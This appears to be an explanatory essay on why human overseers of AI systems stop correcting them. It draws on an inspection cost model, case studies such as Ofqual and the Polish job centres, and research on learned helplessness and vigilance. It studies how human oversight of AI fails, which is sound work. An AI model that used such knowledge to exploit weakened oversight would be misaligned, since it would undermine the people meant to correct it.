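# When human overseers of AI stop intervening because intervention feels futile

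## How futility changes what an overseer does

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system and correcting, overriding or stopping it when needed. A radiologist reviews the scans a program has flagged and overrules it when it is wrong. A programmer reads an AI agent's code before it goes live. A clerk confirms or changes the category a computer has assigned to a job seeker. Organisations rely on such people wherever a wrong output could do serious damage, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require them for high-risk systems.

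Human oversight only works if the overseer acts on what they see. An overseer may not act because they trust the system, are tired, fear what happens to people who contradict it, or have concluded that stepping in makes no difference. Futility is easy to confuse with the other reasons because, from the outside, the overseer does the same thing in each case, which is to keep clicking "approve".

An overseer is anyone who oversees an AI system, whether as a job, a side duty or a volunteer role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) names two usual candidates: domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge the output, and oversight experts, who are trained to spot AI failures. The role can overlap with ordinary use of the system, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). A radiologist who uses a diagnostic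 tool every day also becomes its overseer whenever she overrides it or reports a pattern of mistakes.

An intervention is any act meant to change what the system does or what follows from its output, such as a correction, an override, a rejection, a report or a stop. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) reserves the term for people with both the competence and the authority to change the output, which excludes someone who can only file a report. The wider sense is more useful for studying futility, because people without authority have the most reason to think their reports have no effect.

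### Ignored, reversed, repeated

The efficacy of intervention is the chance that an intervention changes the outcome. It can be low for quite different reasons.

The system, or the organisation around it, may simply ignore the intervention. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students ended up with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group. The group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is the privacy watchdog for EU institutions. (The briefing covers rule-based systems as well as AI. A reviewer without power is in much the same position under either.)

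Sometimes an intervention takes effect, but someone or something later reverses it. A supervisor reinstates the machine's decision at the end of the shift, or an overnight data import writes the old value back over the corrected one. Overseers may take a long time to notice this, because the screen confirmed the change and they have moved on to other cases. Once they do notice, they have reason to wonder whether all their earlier corrections lasted.

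A correction can also hold while the same error turns up again in the next batch. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report is overseeing in real time, and the tool will repeat the mistake unless its developers hear about it and act. Her correction helps this patient, whose diagnosis is now right, but it is futile if she wanted the tool to stop making the error. By the fortieth identical correction, stopping the error may well be the outcome she cares about.

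Perceived futility is an overseer's belief, true or not, that intervening will have almost no effect. The belief affects what the overseer does, but not whether intervening would work. One clerk may go on conscientiously correcting records that an overnight import changes back. Another may give up on a report form because no reply ever came, even though engineers read the reports. Showing people the results of their reports helps the second clerk, but the only honest remedy for the first is to fix the import.

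Overseers are poorly placed to find out whether intervening makes a difference. They would need to know the contingency, which is the difference between the probability of an outcome if they act and its probability if they do not. An overseer who always intervenes or never intervenes sees evidence about only one of these probabilities. The one who has given up is worse off, because they no longer see the results of intervening, which could have changed their mind.

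### When looking is worth the time

It is not obvious why a belief about acting should affect how hard someone looks. A small model makes the link visible. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an overseer decides, for each output, whether to inspect it. Inspecting pays when

q × d × (e × B − a) > c

Here q is the share of outputs that are faulty, d is the chance that an inspection finds the fault if there is one, and e is the efficacy of intervention. B, a and c are measured in minutes. B is the harm that a successful intervention averts, measured as the time somebody would otherwise spend cleaning up, a is the time it takes to intervene, and c is the time it takes to inspect. The bracket gives the net gain from intervening once a fault has been found, and the terms in front of it give the chance that an inspection finds one.

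Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty (q = 0.02) and an inspection catches 80% of faults (d = 0.8). A missed fault wastes 500 minutes, intervening takes 20 and inspecting takes 3. If every intervention works (e = 1), intervening on a detected fault saves 500 − 20 = 480 minutes. An inspection then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 480 = 7.68 minutes, which is more than the 3 it takes, so the overseer should inspect. If only 40% of interventions work (e = 0.4), intervening saves an average of 0.4 × 500 − 20 = 180 minutes. An inspection then saves only 2.88 minutes, slightly less than it takes, so inspecting is no longer worthwhile. But intervening on a fault the overseer has already seen would still save an average of 180 minutes.

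So as intervention becomes less effective, an overseer stops inspecting outputs long before they stop acting on known faults. With these numbers, inspection stops being worthwhile once efficacy drops below about 0.415, while acting on a known fault stays worthwhile down to 0.04. This is because the overseer spends time inspecting every output but intervenes only when there is a fault. Finding one fault takes 62.5 inspections on average, or 187.5 minutes, so inspection is worthwhile if intervening then gains 480 minutes but not if it gains 180.

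The gap widens as the system improves. If only 1% of outputs are faulty, finding each faulty one takes 375 minutes of inspection, and inspecting is worthwhile only when efficacy is above 0.79. Overseers would then stop checking a fairly reliable system even though most of their interventions worked.

Other accounts also treat checking as a choice about how to spend time. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer who skims a code change is weighing effort against benefit, and shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how deeply to verify, with deeper checks taking more effort, and finds that behaviour changes abruptly at certain points rather than gradually. That fits the example above, in which inspections worth 2.88 and 3.1 minutes lead to opposite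 habits.

The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the error rate below which checking a system is not worth the time. In his model, it takes an average of 5 minutes to find a defect when there is one, 10 minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it later if it is missed. The threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The model has no efficacy term because Lijo assumes that a repaired defect stays repaired. If repairs held only 40% of the time, finding a defect would save 240 minutes instead of 600, and the threshold would rise to 5 / (240 − 10), or about 2.2%. An overseer following the model would then stop checking a system with a 2% error rate.

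Theory and some laboratory evidence suggest that people adjust mental effort to how much it can achieve. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, argue formally that the amount of control a person has limits how much better one choice can turn out than another, so someone who believes they have little control has little reason to spend effort on choosing. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested a related theory while recording brain activity. Their participants put in more mental effort when the reward was larger, and also when effort had more influence over getting it. The review *Cognitive control* states the theory partly in terms of self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the task. This is close to efficacy of intervention but not the same, since an overseer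 can be confident of spotting a fault and still doubt that anyone will fix it. None of this work put people in charge of an AI system, so it supports claims about oversight only by analogy.

A field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba provides more relevant evidence. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent that handled the standard ones. Supervisors could take over a chat whenever they chose, and an algorithm also passed them chats that were going wrong. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that when the algorithm passed on a chat because the AI had met a problem it could not solve, customers rated the chat about as highly as chats in the control group. When it passed on a chat because the customer was already frustrated,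 ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and workers sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that workers save their effort when a failure looks hard to recover from, which corresponds to a low e in the model. This reading seems plausible to me only up to a point.

The evidence is chat logs and transcripts, which show what workers did but not what they believed. Angry customers are also unpleasant to deal with, which would make intervening less appealing without making it less effective. Pay is a less likely explanation, because workers earned the same for a supervised chat whatever had gone wrong in it. Supervisors who took over on their own initiative did so earlier, before the customer's mood had worsened, and they kept up their effort. But an early takeover is both more likely to succeed and less unpleasant,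 so this finding doesn't show whether futility or unpleasantness is the better explanation.

### Trust, fatigue and fear

The same figure of 2.88 minutes can come from causes that have nothing to do with futility. Keep efficacy at 1 and change one other number at a time:

| Cause | Changed value | Worth of inspecting (cost: 3 minutes) | Gain from acting on a fault already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
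| None | – | 7.68 | 480 |
| Futility | e = 0.4 | 2.88 | 180 |
| Trust | q = 0.0075 | 2.88 | 480 |
| Fatigue | d = 0.3 | 2.88 | 480 |
| Fear | a = 320 | 2.88 | 180 |

Trust is a belief that faults are rare. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. One checked the output at first and stopped after seeing that it was good. This may be sensible, since the best choice under the model is not to look if only 0.75% of outputs are faulty. It becomes a problem when the belief is wrong. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafts it was checking contained errors a tenth as often as they did, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, against none when it had the true rate. Because the reviewer was a language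 model, the result illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence about people. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, can also lower d, when someone sees a fault and explains it away.

Fatigue lowers d, the chance of finding a fault that is there. This decline over long watches is known as the vigilance decrement. A bad display can also lower d, even when the overseer is fresh and willing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when the display listed an agent's steps at length.

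Fear makes overseers more reluctant to intervene. The EDPS describes operators who leave an output alone because they worry about the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. In the table, a = 320 means the overseer treats the prospect of a reprimand as equivalent to 300 extra minutes of work.

These causes also combine. If only efficacy falls, to 0.7, an inspection is worth 5.28 minutes. If only the believed share of faults falls, to 1.1%, it is worth 4.22 minutes. The overseer keeps inspecting in either case. If both fall, an inspection is worth 2.90 minutes, and the overseer stops.

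### What a low override rate leaves open

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that overseers reject or change. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a profile before approving it, but official data show an override rate below 1%, Mileszyk and Tarkowski report in *Automating Society Report 2020*. They conclude that the system greatly influenced the final decision even though it only made suggestions.

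Clerks overrode the algorithm's profiles of unemployed people less than 1% of the time. They may have felt that intervening was futile, but the rate is also consistent with other explanations, including that they mostly agreed with the algorithm. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes some clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker, which looks like trust or deference, and others who used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The rules also made a category difficult to change. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also cites heavy workloads, poor training, a lack of guidance on when to override, and local managers who discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a study of the same system, found that policy, organisation,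 professional norms and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it.

Asking overseers for their judgement separately from their action can help narrow down why they don't intervene. Suppose they first record whether an output is right, on a form that no manager sees and that has no effect on the system, and only then decide what to do about it. The organisation pays for the time, so they lose nothing by inspecting. An overseer who marks a faulty output as right has failed to detect the fault. Many of the 36 participants in a programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed hidden defects in this way while feeling highly confident. An overseer who marks the output as wrong but lets it through anyway knows about the fault. Neither trust nor fatigue explains that, which leaves futility or fear.

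Many overseers, though, would probably mark the fault and correct it. In every row of the table, acting on a fault already seen is worth at least 180 minutes, so all of these overseers should act once someone else covers the time spent looking. Their corrections would show that they had stopped looking for faults, but not why.

A sharper test is to restore efficacy in a randomly chosen part of the work. Management guarantees that rejections there will hold and tells the overseers so, but leaves the workload, the error rate and the penalties unchanged. If interventions return in that part and nowhere else, perceived futility was at least part of the cause. In the model, the guarantee raises the value of an inspection from 2.88 back to 7.68 minutes for an overseer who had stopped out of futility. An overseer who had stopped out of trust gains nothing, because they never doubted that a rejection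 would work. Fear is harder to rule out, since a guarantee from management may also sound like permission to reject. Management could therefore promise a second group that nobody will suffer for a rejection, without changing what happens to the rejections themselves.

Futility may still be why overseers stopped intervening, even if they don't start again once intervention can work. Overseers who have stopped looking may not notice the change, and in learned helplessness, passivity persists even after control becomes available.

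## Experiments on learned helplessness

Psychologists discovered learned helplessness by accident. In the 1960s, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs electric shocks in a conditioning experiment. Most of the dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have ended by jumping over a low hurdle. To find out why, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, students in the same laboratory, ran experiments that separated an unpleasant experience from a lack of control over it, two things that usually occur together in working life.

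### Shocks with and without control

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, compared three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group hung in a harness and received 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. They could end each shock by pressing a panel beside the head. The yoked group had the same harness and panels, but pressing did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the escape group had taken, on average, to end the corresponding one, so the two groups received the same amount of shock. A control group received none.

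The next day all 24 dogs went into a different apparatus, a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor and continued until the dog jumped the barrier or the trial timed out. Over ten trials, the yoked dogs failed to escape 7.25 times on average, compared with 2.63 for the escape group and 2.25 for the unshocked dogs. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials, compared with one of the unshocked dogs and none of the escape group.

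Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would end a shock, and had carried this expectation into the new box. Pain alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because the escape group had received just as much shock. A habit of moving the wrong way can't explain it either, because earlier work had produced the same failures in dogs that a drug had paralysed during the shocks.

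Some of the yoked dogs occasionally jumped the barrier, which stopped the shock, but on the next trial they went back to enduring it. In untreated dogs, one escape reliably predicts more. Seligman and Maier suggested that the yoked dogs' earlier experience had made it harder for them to connect the jump with the relief. If overseers respond similarly, someone who has seen many corrections fail might attribute a successful one to luck.

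A further experiment tested whether early control over shocks protects dogs from the effects of later losing it. Nine dogs first spent ten trials in the box, where jumping ended the shock. The next day they received 64 inescapable shocks in the harness, and the day after they returned to the box. They escaped about as well as dogs that had never had inescapable shocks, while dogs that had gone straight into the harness did much worse. Seligman and Maier later called this protection immunization. A comparison group that started in the box with shocks they could not end gained no protection, so familiarity with the box does not explain the effect.

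The immunized dogs also pressed the harness panels more than the others did, because early control had made them persist even when pressing was useless.

### What there is to learn

The yoked dogs had to learn that the contingency was zero, meaning that a shock was just as likely to end if they did nothing as if they pressed the panel. Every shock did end, and some must have ended while a dog was pressing, so a dog that considered only what followed its own presses would sometimes have seen pressing appear to work. To learn that pressing was useless, it also had to register what happened when it did nothing.

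An overseer's successes can mislead in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system proposes benefit payments and a clerk reviews them. In one month she rejects 50 wrong amounts, and 30 of them are right by payday. She runs out of time and lets another 50 through, and a later audit corrects 25 of those. If the two sets of cases are otherwise alike, the contingency is

30/50 − 25/50 = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

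Most of her rejections seem to work, but only one in ten makes a difference. Now suppose the office abolishes the audit, so nobody corrects the amounts she lets through, and handles rejections so badly that only 15 of 50 take effect. The contingency is now 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, so her rejections do three times as much good as before, yet she sees 35 of 50 fail. A clerk who judges by her success rate would feel useful before these changes and useless after them.

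### Students, noise and explanations

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, ran a human version with 96 psychology students and a 110-decibel tone. Students in two of the groups were told they could do something to stop the tone, but only one of those groups had a button that worked. A third group skipped this stage. All three groups then used a box with a sliding knob, which stopped the tone if they pushed it to one end on one trial and to the opposite end on the next. Students who had heard the inescapable tone failed to stop it on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those who had been able to stop it earlier and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

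Seligman and Maier gave their groups equal amounts of shock, but Hiroto did not give his groups equal amounts of noise. The inescapable group heard five seconds of tone per trial and the escape group heard an average of 1.4 seconds, so greater exposure could account for some of the difference in their results. Hiroto replied that the groups rated the noise as almost equally unpleasant, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

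He also told half the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that the experimenter controlled the solution and they would be guessing. The knob worked identically for everyone, but students who were told they would be guessing moved it in time to prevent the tone 3.2 times on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. The instructions made no difference to outright failures to escape. This result seems particularly relevant to oversight because a statement from the person in charge was enough to reduce useful action, whatever the students had experienced beforehand.

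People, unlike dogs, can also ask why their efforts failed. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, revised the theory to take account of this. They argued that someone who finds their actions ineffective looks for a cause, and that the cause they settle on determines how far the helplessness spreads and how long it lasts. A stable cause makes them expect failure in future, and a global cause makes them expect it in other situations. Here is how the scheme would apply to a reviewer whose correction has disappeared:

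| The reviewer's explanation | Expects failure next month? | Expects failure on other tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| A glitch lost this correction | No | No |
| The import always overwrites this field | Yes | No |
| IT has frozen every system this week | No | Yes, for now |
| Nobody here acts on what reviewers find | Yes | Yes |

All four reviewers have lost the same correction. Only the last one has reason to stop reviewing altogether.

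Abramson and colleagues also distinguish personal helplessness, in which someone believes that others could succeed where they cannot, from universal helplessness, in which they believe nobody could. Both make people passive, but only personal helplessness lowers self-esteem. The paper quotes the psychologist Albert Bandura, who argued that people who doubt their own ability need to build competence, whereas people who expect no response from their surroundings need the surroundings to change. Training will not help a reviewer who already spots the errors and correctly believes that nobody fixes them.

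Some of the evidence fits the scheme well. Abramson and colleagues describe an experiment by Roth and Kubal in which people failed at one task and then went to what they thought was a separate study. Those who believed the first task predicted college grades did worse in the second study than those who thought the first task was just an experiment in learning. Tennen and Eller gave people unsolvable problems labelled as getting either easier or harder. People who failed at the supposedly easy problems did worse on a later task, while those who failed at the supposedly hard ones did better.

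Most of the studies that Abramson and colleagues discuss came before their theory, and few measured how participants explained their failures. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their interpretations post hoc. Two experiments that did influence participants' explanations found no deficit on the later test task, even in participants who had experienced loss of control without any suggested explanation. The task may have been too insensitive to show a deficit.

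### Control as the thing learned

The original theory was that lack of control taught animals they were helpless, and that animals with control stayed normal because they never learned this. Seligman and Maier have since reversed the theory. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence that prolonged adversity produces passivity by itself, and that animals escape this passivity by learning that they have control.

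The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which rats could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Shock strongly activates cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, and this activation leads to the later passivity. When a rat has control, a circuit in the prefrontal cortex detects that turning the wheel ends the shock and dampens the response of those cells. When researchers silenced the prefrontal region during the shocks, rats with control turned the wheel as well as ever but later behaved as if they had lacked control. When researchers activated the region in rats that could not end the shocks, those rats later escaped well.

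Control over shocks in adolescence still protected rats from the effects of inescapable shocks 56 days later. In another experiment, control over shocks protected rats a week later against the effects of social defeat by another rat, in a different room on a different floor. Most of these experiments used males. Female rats learned to turn the wheel equally well but gained no protection, apparently because they learned it as a habit. The circuit that protected the males responds to whether an action causes its outcome, and habit learning bypasses that circuit.

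If something similar holds for overseers, they would need to stop a fault and see that their intervention worked, preferably before they start work on a live system where some interventions will fail. Sparing them futile experiences would not be enough. An overseer of a very reliable system might never get to stop a fault on the job, so training would have to provide that experience.

A trainee whose drill is to click "reject" on every flagged item may get quick at it without learning anything about what rejecting achieves, somewhat as the female rats learned to turn the wheel. A better exercise might mix cases where rejecting changes the result with cases where it does not, and have the trainee work out which are which. A skills test would not show whether the exercise had worked, since the female rats had the skill and were still not protected.

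For overseers who have already given up, encouragement may not be enough. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced passive dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, after which the dogs escaped on their own. Abramson and colleagues review a study in people by Teasdale, which compared real success with recalling similar past successes. Both changed how participants explained their initial failure, but only real success improved their performance. These results suggest guiding a discouraged overseer through an actual correction until it takes effect.

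These are extrapolations. In *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) hypothesize that people could learn controllability through training, as a way of treating depression. Like the immunized dogs, a clerk trained this way could keep correcting records for longer, but if an overnight import wipes out every correction, none of them will last.

### Lack of control or rarity of success

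In most helplessness experiments, people who lose control also stop being rewarded for trying, and either change could make them give up. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, separated the two with a game in which 120 students chose repeatedly from a grid of 120 keys. Players lost one point for trying a new key and won 11 with a fixed probability. Pressing a familiar key took no points and, for players with control, earned none.

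Half the students had control throughout. Each of the others was paired with one of these students. For the first 50 of 100 trials, they received a reward only when their partner did, whichever key they pressed. They had control for the last 50 trials. The chance that a new key produced a reward was 10%, 20% or 100%, depending on the group. With control, trying new keys was always the best strategy on average, though at 10% it gained only 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points per try.

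At 10%, students gave up to the same extent whether or not they had ever lacked control. The share of trials on which they tried a new key fell from about 70% to about 40%. At 20%, students who had always had control kept trying new keys on about 70% of trials. Those who had lacked it fell to about 40% and stayed low after control returned, although the difference was only marginally significant by the final 25 trials. At 100%, students who had lacked control recovered as soon as they got it back. The classic pattern of helplessness therefore appeared only at 20%. Measures of students' perceived control did not track who gave up.

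Teodorescu and Erev explain this by supposing that people rely on a few remembered attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, someone who recalls three at random will remember no successes 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If one in five succeeds, this happens 0.8³ = 51% of the time. People therefore often fail to recall rare successes, even when those successes are large enough to justify the effort. This could discourage even an overseer whose interventions always work, because most inspections turn up nothing to correct.

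Hew and Bramley, in *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026), reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment with 93 online participants. Each participant tried to keep one slider, Z, inside a target range by moving one of two others, X and Y. Participants lost a point for each intervention and earned five for each time step with Z in the range. During three training rounds, half the participants had sliders that influenced each other strongly and predictably. For the other half, the influence was weak and erratic, and the sliders moved much more randomly. Everyone had strong control in the three test rounds. Hew and Bramley also varied how easily participants earned points by making the target range wide for some and narrow for others.

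Participants who had trained with low control made an estimated 4.57 fewer interventions in the test (p = 0.010). The width of the target made almost no difference (0.68 interventions, p = 0.696). So how often participants intervened seemed to depend on control rather than the availability of reward.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. Hew and Bramley report how many training interventions each group made and what followed them, and these counts show how often a reward came after an intervention, whether or not the intervention had caused it:

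| Training condition | Interventions | Followed by a reward |
|---|---|---|
| High control, wide target | 1,242 | 27.5% |
| High control, narrow target | 1,454 | 16.9% |
| Low control, wide target | 1,512 | 10.3% |
| Low control, narrow target | 1,124 | 4.7% |

Participants with low control were also rewarded less often for intervening, which Teodorescu and Erev would expect to discourage them. But a wide target also raised the rate of reward without leading to more intervention. This suggests that the frequency of reward is not the whole explanation, although a sample of 93 could easily miss a modest effect.

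"Reward" also means different things in the two games. In the key game, once players had control, they could earn rewards only by trying something new. In the slider game, a wide target also made it easier to earn points without doing anything. For an overseer, reward in the key game resembles how often corrections visibly work, while reward in the slider game resembles how often the system gets things right without correction. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019), a research review, argues that having a choice, having an effect and receiving frequent rewards all contribute to perceived control, which seems a safer starting point than either experiment alone.

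Hew and Bramley also found that participants who made more ineffective interventions in training rated their control lower but intervened more in the test. Perhaps some people intervene a lot regardless of what they conclude about the results. Either way, a survey in which overseers report little influence would not show that they have stopped trying.

### From the laboratory to the job

None of these participants was overseeing an AI system, and offices differ from laboratories in ways that affect what the experiments can support. One difference is that shocks and loud noise hurt, while reviewing outputs may be dull or frustrating but is rarely like receiving inescapable shocks. This is a serious problem for applying the newer theory, which explains passivity as a response to prolonged adversity and is based on how shocks affect rats' brains.

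It is less of a problem for the simpler claim that people try less after finding that trying achieves nothing. Hiroto's students rated the tone as only moderately unpleasant. In Hiroto and Seligman (1975), people who had worked on unsolvable puzzles later failed to escape from noise, and people who had heard inescapable noise later failed to solve anagrams. In the key and slider games, participants lost only points.

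Another difference is how long the effects last. According to Baratta and colleagues, the effects of inescapable shock in animals last only two or three days. If helplessness at work faded as quickly, a few days off would end it. But when Seligman and Maier retested the six most passive dogs from the original experiment after a week, five still failed on every trial. Those dogs had already failed repeatedly in the same box, whereas earlier dogs that first entered it 48 hours after the shocks had recovered. An overseer who returns on Monday to the screen where last week's corrections disappeared is in a situation closer to that of the five dogs.

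People may also recover quickly once control is obvious. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, participants became passive after repeated exposure to unpleasant events they could not control, but began avoiding such events again when a new setting gave them control. Students in the key game recovered at once when every new key paid off, and only slowly, if at all, when one in five did. An organisation that repairs a broken correction process should therefore expect its overseers to recover more slowly where faults are rare, since they will have few chances to notice the repair.

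Losing a little control can also make people try harder. Abramson and colleagues list four studies in which people performed better after uncontrollable events, and suggest that the participants may have been trying to reassert control or had not yet concluded that they were helpless. A reviewer whose first few corrections have no visible effect might correct more, add comments and follow up with the developers. Her override rate would rise just as she was learning that overriding did not work, and a manager watching that rate would not see a problem until the reviewer gave up.

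The most basic objection is that an overseer who gives up may be right. The yoked dogs typically stopped pressing the panels after about 30 shocks, and this was correct, because the panels did nothing. They made their mistake the next day, when they stayed in a box they could have escaped. In the key game, students without control also did best by not trying new keys, and this became a mistake only after the rules changed.

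Abramson and colleagues use the word "helpless" more broadly, for anyone who becomes passive because they expect to have no control, whether or not they are right. That makes sense for a theory of depression, since a true belief can be as depressing as a false one. In oversight, it would apply the same label to a clerk who stops correcting records because the import overwrites her corrections and a clerk who still doesn't correct them months after someone has fixed the import. Only the second is helpless in the strict sense, and the experiments on restoring effort apply to her. The first is right that her corrections don't last, and she would probably start again if they did.

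## Experiments on sustained monitoring and the sense of control

People who watch for rare events get worse at spotting them within half an hour, even when nothing has discouraged them. An overseer who misses faults late in a shift may have given up on intervening, or may have been watching for too long. Laboratory research on monitoring helps distinguish these two causes, although almost none of it was designed to study futility.

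### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He built a simulated radar display, the clock test, in which a pointer moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump that the observer had to report. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes a modern version in which a dot moves every two seconds and makes a double jump on only about 3% of its moves, or 32 times in about 33 minutes.

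Mackworth's observers became about 10% less accurate in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, and their accuracy then fell more slowly, according to National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

According to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging observers to pay special attention had no effect.

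### Seeing a signal and reporting it

An observer who misses a signal may have been unable to tell it from the background, or may have suspected something and kept quiet. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence of a signal, and that signals give more on average than other events, though the amounts overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

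Lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion both reduce hits, which are signals the observer reports. But false alarms become more common when sensitivity falls and rarer when the criterion gets stricter, as *Beyond detection rate* explains (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025).

Perceived futility should make the criterion stricter. Take the earlier example of an overseer for whom a missed fault wastes 500 minutes and intervening takes 20. She looks at an output and thinks there is a probability P that it is faulty. Intervening costs her 20 minutes either way, and if there is a fault it saves an average of e × 500, where e is the efficacy of intervention. So she should intervene when

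P × e × 500 > 20, or P > 0.04 / e

If every intervention works, a 4% suspicion is enough. If only 40% of them work, she should wait until she is 10% sure. Suppose that 2% of outputs are faulty and that her d′ is 2. The change then moves her criterion from 0.36 to 0.85, and she reports 56% of faults instead of 74%. Other changes could reduce her hits by the same amount:

| What changes | Hits | False alarms |
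|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 9% |
| Only 40% of interventions work, so she needs more evidence | 56% | 3% |
| Her sensitivity halves | 56% | 20% |
| She skips 24% of outputs | 56% | 7% |

Futility could also produce the last row, since inspecting outputs stops being worthwhile long before acting on a known fault does. The vigilance researchers Jerison and Pickett argued in 1963 that observers continually decide whether to attend to the display at all. Skipping is hard to detect from the results. An analyst who didn't know about the skipped outputs would calculate a d′ of 1.66 and a criterion of 0.67, and would wrongly conclude that the overseer had become less perceptive and more cautious, when she had judged the outputs she looked at exactly as before.

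If futility is at work, then, hits and false alarms should fall together, while sensitivity stays the same whenever the person is looking.

Klein and Feltmate recount how findings have differed on whether observers detect fewer signals during a watch because they become less sensitive or more cautious about reporting them. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious but no less sensitive, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, John Swets, who had helped to develop signal detection theory, concluded that the consistent result was a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, which often explained the entire drop in hits. Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions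 from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in most of them.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that conclusion in 2016. Observers in many vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms, so when they become more cautious, only their hits can fall, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for names of four-legged animals and mixed in names of other animals, which drew more false alarms. Comparing responses to these two kinds of word alone, they found that people became more cautious over time but no less sensitive.

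Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this work had neglected important parts of existing theory. Klein and Feltmate also think that dismissing sensitivity losses altogether goes too far. They describe a later analysis that used a method less vulnerable to the problem and found lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses in responding. When researchers applied the same method to a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, they found lapses instead.

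Observers could become more cautious and have more lapses, as futility predicts, without feeling that reporting was futile. They may at first expect more signals than there are, then become more cautious as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation. In the example above, the overseer's criterion would rise just as far if every intervention worked but she lowered her estimate of the share of faulty outputs from 2% to 0.76%.

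### Rare targets

A double jump on the clock lasts only a moment, whereas an overseer can usually study an output for as long as she likes. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied the effect of rare targets under these easier conditions, in a simulated baggage search where the image stayed on the screen. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

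Wolfe and Van Wert attribute these misses to two decisions. When targets are rare, people stop searching each image sooner and need more evidence before calling something a target. Sensitivity generally stays about the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the shift in criterion, the demand for more evidence, as a consistent finding across this research. Some misses also occur because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* discusses this habit, which an overseer who approves nearly everything could easily acquire.

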